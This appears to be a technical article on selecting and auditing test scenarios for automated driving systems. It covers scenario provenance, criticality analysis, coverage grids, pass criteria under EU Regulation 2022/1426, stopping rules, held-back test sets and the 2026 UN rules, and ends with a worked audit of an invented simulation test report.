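The log for each scenario should include the source, the driver or software version that controlled the ego vehicle, and the selection metric and threshold. It should also record whether the ego vehicle's starting speed and position came from the original drive, and which systems have run the scenario since. An example entry is "drone recording, human driver, minimum TTC below 1.5 s, starting speed copied from the recording, not yet run on any version."

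With this log, an auditor can compare each source with the claim:

| Source of scenarios | What the selection depends on | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic filtered by a criticality metric | The recorded drivers and the metric | The system handles these conflicts from real traffic |
| Crash records | Human failures and reporting habits | The system avoids known types of crash |
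| Criticality analysis | The experts, data and metrics behind it | The test set includes the known causes of danger |
| Complexity scores | The chosen attributes and weights, and partly the recorded driver | One system does better than another in complex traffic |
| Regulatory driver models | The model's assumed reactions and braking | The system avoids collisions that the model avoids |
| Coverage sample | The chosen parameters, ranges and steps | The system passes the tested combinations |
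| Random sample of traffic, or a weighted library | How well the exposure data match the traffic the system will meet | The failure rate is below a stated limit |
| Falsification | The system under test | The system has a particular fault |
| Failures of an earlier version | The earlier version | Known faults have not returned |

The team should report the results for each source separately. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 randomly sampled cut-ins and 40 times in 100 cut-ins from a falsification search. The random sample alone gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1 per cent in traffic, and the 40 failures from the search help the team find out what went wrong. Pooling the results gives 41 failures in 1,100 runs, or 3.7 per cent, which is not the failure rate for either source.

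### Crash records

The advantage of crash records over criticality metrics is that the harm happened, so nobody has to decide which time-to-collision (TTC) value counts as dangerous. But crash records select for situations that human drivers failed to handle. Drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone caused many of the crashes, and the same traffic may be easy for a system that monitors the road continuously.

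The usefulness of such a crash as a test depends on which vehicle the automated system replaces. Suppose a distracted driver drifted into the next lane and hit another car. If the system takes over the distracted driver's car, it only has to stay in its lane. If it takes over the other car, it has to cope with a car drifting into it, which is the harder and more useful test.

Crash records from human traffic also leave out situations that people handle easily but automated vehicles may not. A human driver rarely brakes hard for a plastic bag or fails to recognise a traffic cone. Collision reports from automated vehicles, such as those that California requires from companies testing there, can fill part of this gap. However, each report reflects the software that was driving, so a developer that reuses its own reports is again testing on an earlier version's failures. The reports can also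 help check generated scenarios. If a generator produces mostly head-on collisions and the reports contain mostly low-speed rear-end collisions, the generated set poorly represents what happens on the road.

### Looking for the causes of danger

A criticality analysis starts from the causes of danger rather than from individual drives. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a method for a whole class of automated vehicles in a given area of operation. So the resulting catalogue does not depend on the weaknesses of one developer's vehicle.

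The basic unit is the criticality phenomenon, a factor in a scenario that is associated with higher criticality. Occlusion is an example, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Experts or data suggest a phenomenon, and the analysts define it precisely enough for a program to find it in recordings.
2. They use a criticality metric and a threshold to check whether situations with the phenomenon are more critical.
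3. They model how the phenomenon raises criticality and check whether the model explains the data well enough.
4. They derive classes of scenarios from the model, then individual scenarios for a catalogue.

The third step guards against coincidental associations. For example, vans may park mostly in busy shopping streets, where drivers brake hard more often anyway. A team that relied only on the association between parked vans and hard braking might fill its test set with scenarios in which the vans hide nobody.

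Neurohr and colleagues also separate dangers that exist in human traffic from those that arise because a vehicle relies on sensors. They assume perfect perception when analysing the first kind and use real perception for the second. The catalogue therefore includes dangers such as a camera blinded by low sun, although crash records from human drivers may contain little about them.

The second step still depends partly on how people drove, because it measures criticality in traffic they drove through. If nearly all drivers slow down beside parked vans, the vans may show little association with low TTC values and drop out of the analysis. Using many drivers makes the result less sensitive to any one of them, but it does not remove the effect of a habit they share.

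The method also assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that each will leave traces in the data as more is collected. Neurohr and colleagues call their evidence for this non-conclusive, and it concerns highly automated cars with cameras, radar and lidar in German cities. A danger that only future automated vehicles create cannot appear in traffic data until those vehicles are on the road.

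### Covering the parameter space

A coverage sample is chosen without using outcomes. If a team tests every combination of gap and speed on a grid, no vehicle's performance affects which cut-ins the team runs. The sample still depends on the system through the choice of parameters. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a system whose response depends on the colour of the vehicle ahead. A scenario description without colour is incomplete for that system, although colour is irrelevant for another. A team tends to include the parameters it believes its system responds to, so the grid is likely to miss a weakness the team doesn't suspect.

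The step size is also arbitrary. The cut-in with five parameters and ten values for each gave 100,000 combinations. If the team halves every step, there are 3.2 million, and the same 100,000 tests of the same vehicle cover about 3 per cent of them instead of 100 per cent.

Combinatorial methods reduce the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of parameter values appear at least once. For the cut-in, this takes at least 100 tests. But any three of the parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 100 tests can cover at most a tenth of them. Such a set could easily miss a failure that occurs only with a short gap, a high closing speed and a wet road together.

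A team can reduce these problems by taking its parameter list from a source outside the development group and by drawing a random value within each grid cell instead of always using the midpoint. Zhao and colleagues stress that even full coverage does not measure how much risk remains, because it measures which conditions the team has tried, not how often the system would fail on the road.

### Fixing the pass criterion

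If the team sets the pass criterion after seeing the results, it can move the limit until the system passes. It should also avoid deriving the limit from what its own system can do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated driving systems in the European Union, contains a criterion that meets both conditions. The vehicle must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if TTC exceeds

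v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

when the car is 30 centimetres into the lane. Here v is the closing speed and β is the assumed maximum braking. The time before emergency braking starts is ρ, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term covers the braking itself, and the other two cover the delay. The duty applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in.

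For most vehicles, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 10/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, β is 2.4 and τ is 0.12, so the limit rises to 2.24 seconds and 22.4 metres. These values stay the same however slowly a developer's software reacts. But the closing speed depends partly on the vehicle's own speed, so the team must decide in advance who sets the vehicle's speed.

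The rules for excluding runs belong in the same document. Exclusions can affect some groups of scenarios far more than others, as they did in the complexity experiment by Ponn and colleagues. A team that decides case by case whether a collision was the other driver's fault can shift the failure rate considerably without changing the pass criterion.

### Deciding when to stop

Zhao and colleagues identify the lack of a stopping rule as one of the main open questions in scenario-based testing. Coverage targets do not provide one, for the reasons above. To support a claim about a failure rate, the team can apply Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles to scenarios drawn at random from traffic. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs 2,995 random scenarios without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,740.

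The team has to choose between these plans before testing starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and only then extends the campaign to 4,740. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the original plan 5 per cent of the time, but with the extension it would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time.

The formula also assumes that scenarios are independent and that the failure probability stays the same, so the software must not change during the campaign. Bayesian methods can use earlier evidence and may need fewer tests, but their results depend on how well the team has expressed its prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues describe a conservative version that uses only partial prior knowledge and reports the most cautious result consistent with it.

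Testing directly against targets for whole journeys is still impractical. The regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or roughly 3,400 years of continuous driving. To use scenario tests instead, a team would also need to know how often each scenario occurs per hour and how often a failure in it would kill someone.

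### Holding back unseen scenarios

A small fixed catalogue loses its value as developers learn what is in it. Suppose a company keeps 59 randomly chosen scenarios. If it tests one version and that version passes them all, the company can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the version's failure rate is below 5 per cent. But suppose it tries 20 versions on the same scenarios and releases the first to pass them all. If every version has a true failure rate of 5 per cent and they fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass, even though it is no better than the others.

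Real versions share many faults, so chance alone would usually have a smaller effect, but deliberate tuning adds to it. Engineers who know that the catalogue contains a cut-in at 20 metres can adjust the function until it passes that test, and it may still fail at 17 metres.

Somebody outside the development team should keep the held-back set, report only the overall result, and count how often the team uses the set. Once the developers have seen a scenario, for instance to find a fault, it moves to the regression set and a new one replaces it. The developers can know the logical scenario and its parameter ranges, as long as the concrete values stay hidden.

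The data also has to be split by whole recording, or by whole location, because two scenarios from one drone recording may show the same braking wave from the viewpoints of neighbouring cars. If one is in the development set and the other is in the held-back set, the held-back scenario is hardly unseen.

### Repeating the selection after a change

Failures of the previous version belong in a regression set, which the team runs after every change to check that repaired faults have not returned. The set grows with each version. It does not need to be kept secret, because nobody should use it to estimate a failure rate or compare versions.

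When the driving system changes, testers must repeat any scenario selection that used the old version's behaviour, including falsification searches, libraries adapted to the system's results and surrogates trained on those results. Crash records, coverage grids and random traffic samples remain valid sources, but the new version must drive the scenarios itself. To support a claim about a rate, the new version should drive a fresh random sample if the developers examined the old one while making the change.

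### ISO standards and the SUNRISE framework

Two international standards deal with scenario choice. One of them, ISO 34502, gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during product development and applies to limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. De Gelder and colleagues note that the standard organises risks by function, such as perception, planning and control. Organising risks this way can bring in sensor problems that a filter on time-to-collision (TTC) would miss.

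ISO 34505 covers the next step, turning scenarios into test cases, for systems that drive without constant human supervision (Level 3 and higher). Its scope includes evaluating scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as coverage of requirements and of the operating area. Each test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. Stating the expected result helps testers fix the pass criterion in advance. Neither standard's stated scope mentions circular selection or requires an independent tester.

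The Safety Assurance Framework of SUNRISE, a European research project, covers scenario creation, test assignment, execution and evaluation, the resulting decision, and in-service monitoring. De Gelder and colleagues sort its scenario metrics into six types: completeness, coverage, criticality, diversity, exposure and complexity. Separating exposure and complexity from criticality helps a team select scenarios without relying on near misses. But the framework's account of criticality metrics does not distinguish values produced by the system under test from values produced by another driver, so a team still needs the provenance log. De Gelder and colleagues also say that validating scenario metrics needs further research.

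### Approval in the European Union

Regulation 2022/1426 is more specific and lists a minimum set of scenarios, which apply where relevant to the conditions the system is designed for. Manufacturers must generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations and document how they did so. The parameter values should not be limited to those already in databases, which partly addresses the objection to relying on past crashes.

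Its definition of a critical scenario is less helpful. The term covers rare conditions and weaknesses of the system that lead to "emergency operation", in which the system must act promptly to prevent harm. A vehicle that slows early in heavy rain may never need emergency operation, while another on the same road does, so whether the scenario counts as critical can depend on the system under test. Manufacturers may also support their assumptions with data collected during development, which could come from their own test vehicles.

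The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, chooses combinations of test parameters and records them so that others can repeat the tests. It must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and approval cannot rest on simulation alone. Because the authority picks the parameter values, its tests can work like a held-out set, provided the manufacturer does not know the values in advance. The model assessment report has an entry for the reasons behind the choice of scenarios, where an assessor could record which system's performance was used to select them.

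For simulation, the regulation requires dedicated validation scenarios and metrics, a list of those scenarios, and safety margins that depend on the uncertainty of the results. The scenarios should cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the manufacturer will use the simulation. The authority may run physical tests to check the complete simulation. No rule requires the manufacturer to include scenarios that the simulation rated as harmless, although a random check of these is the only direct way to find missed failures.

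The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated valet parking, also introduces a circular selection. It requires tests in which the vehicle stops for the "smallest relevant object". The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. If this rule is read literally, a system that overlooks a crawling toddler could be tested with a larger dummy and pass. The amendment does contain safeguards. The system must also avoid collisions with all road users in its path, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios. An authority that wants an independent test should choose the dummy itself.

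### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

By early December 2026, neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation was a finished approval regime. In a notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global technical regulation depends on each country's own rule-making.

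The UN Regulation and the global technical regulation on automated driving systems both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests and pass criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority reviews it under the UN Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a designated assessor may review it under the global technical regulation. Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing. Sidley's analysis of the draft adds that the simulations must be credible and that authorities can require more tests.

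This leaves scenario choice largely to the manufacturer, with the assessor as a check. The assessor runs confirmatory tests, and several proposals from 2026 concern how to choose them:

- **Starting from the safety case.** Under a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may consider the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual and may go beyond the conditions for which the system was designed.
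- **Looking for gaps.** SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors may name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request variations on those it tested, as GlobalAutoRegs records.
- **Handling contradictions.** If a confirmatory test reveals an apparent violation, the manufacturer would receive the results and run the same test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). If it gets the same result, it develops a remedy.

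The proposal on gaps would help most against circular selection, because an assessor who only repeats the manufacturer's scenarios can find false results but not situations the manufacturer left out. The procedure for contradictions is sensible for repairing faults, but it reveals the scenario to the developers, so the assessor needs a different scenario to judge the repair.

The guidance is also moving away from statistical rules on how many tests are enough. A Commission proposal on testing a system's fall-back response encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios but removes references to statistical methods for setting sample sizes (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A guidance document for both sets of rules was on the forum's agenda for November 2026.

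Neither these summaries and proposals nor the compliance rules in Regulation 2022/1426 mention circular selection. Independent testers, documented selection methods and simulation checks make circular selection easier to detect. But a manufacturer could satisfy such requirements with scenarios chosen because its own system failed them, and an assessor would notice only by asking how each scenario was chosen.

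### Auditing an invented test report

Suppose a company tests version 3 of a motorway function in simulation, repairs one fault and wants to release the result as version 3.1. Its report draws six conclusions:

| Conclusion in the report | Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 repaired most known cut-in failures | Of 400 cut-ins in which version 2 collided, version 3 collides in 8 | Yes |
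| Version 3 is 50 times safer than version 2 | The same 400 cut-ins | No |
| Version 3 collides in fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins | No collisions in 3,000 random cut-ins from recorded traffic | Yes, within the simulation |
| The simulation is 90 per cent accurate | The 30 most critical simulated cut-ins, repeated on a track, gave the same verdict in 27 cases | No |
| Version 3 brakes too late for a stationary car that the car ahead had hidden | A search found 12 avoidable collisions, and a track test reproduced one | Yes |
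| Version 3.1 is ready for release | It passes the 12 scenarios from that search | No |

The factor of 50 comes entirely from the selection, because a cut-in entered the set of 400 only if version 2 collided in it. To compare the versions, the company should also run version 2 on the 3,000 random cut-ins. If version 2 collided in six of them, that would be reasonable evidence that version 3 is better, but it would not establish a factor of 50.

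The random sample supports the stated rate because no version's performance influenced it and the company had fixed the number of tests beforehand. An auditor should check both points in the log. The result also assumes that cars will cut in ahead of version 3 as they did ahead of the recorded human drivers.

The 90 per cent figure leaves out every cut-in that the simulation rated harmless. The company could drive a random sample of these cut-ins on the track, but 60 tests without a collision would show only that fewer than about 5 per cent of these cut-ins are dangerous in reality. The claim of one in 1,000 would still depend mainly on the accuracy of the simulation.

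For version 3.1, the 12 repaired scenarios join the regression set, along with the 400 from version 2. The company then has to repeat the search, since the repair may have created a new weakness, and run a new random sample. At ten seconds each, 3,000 cut-ins take a little over eight hours of simulated driving, which is too little time to justify releasing version 3.1 based on version 3's results.
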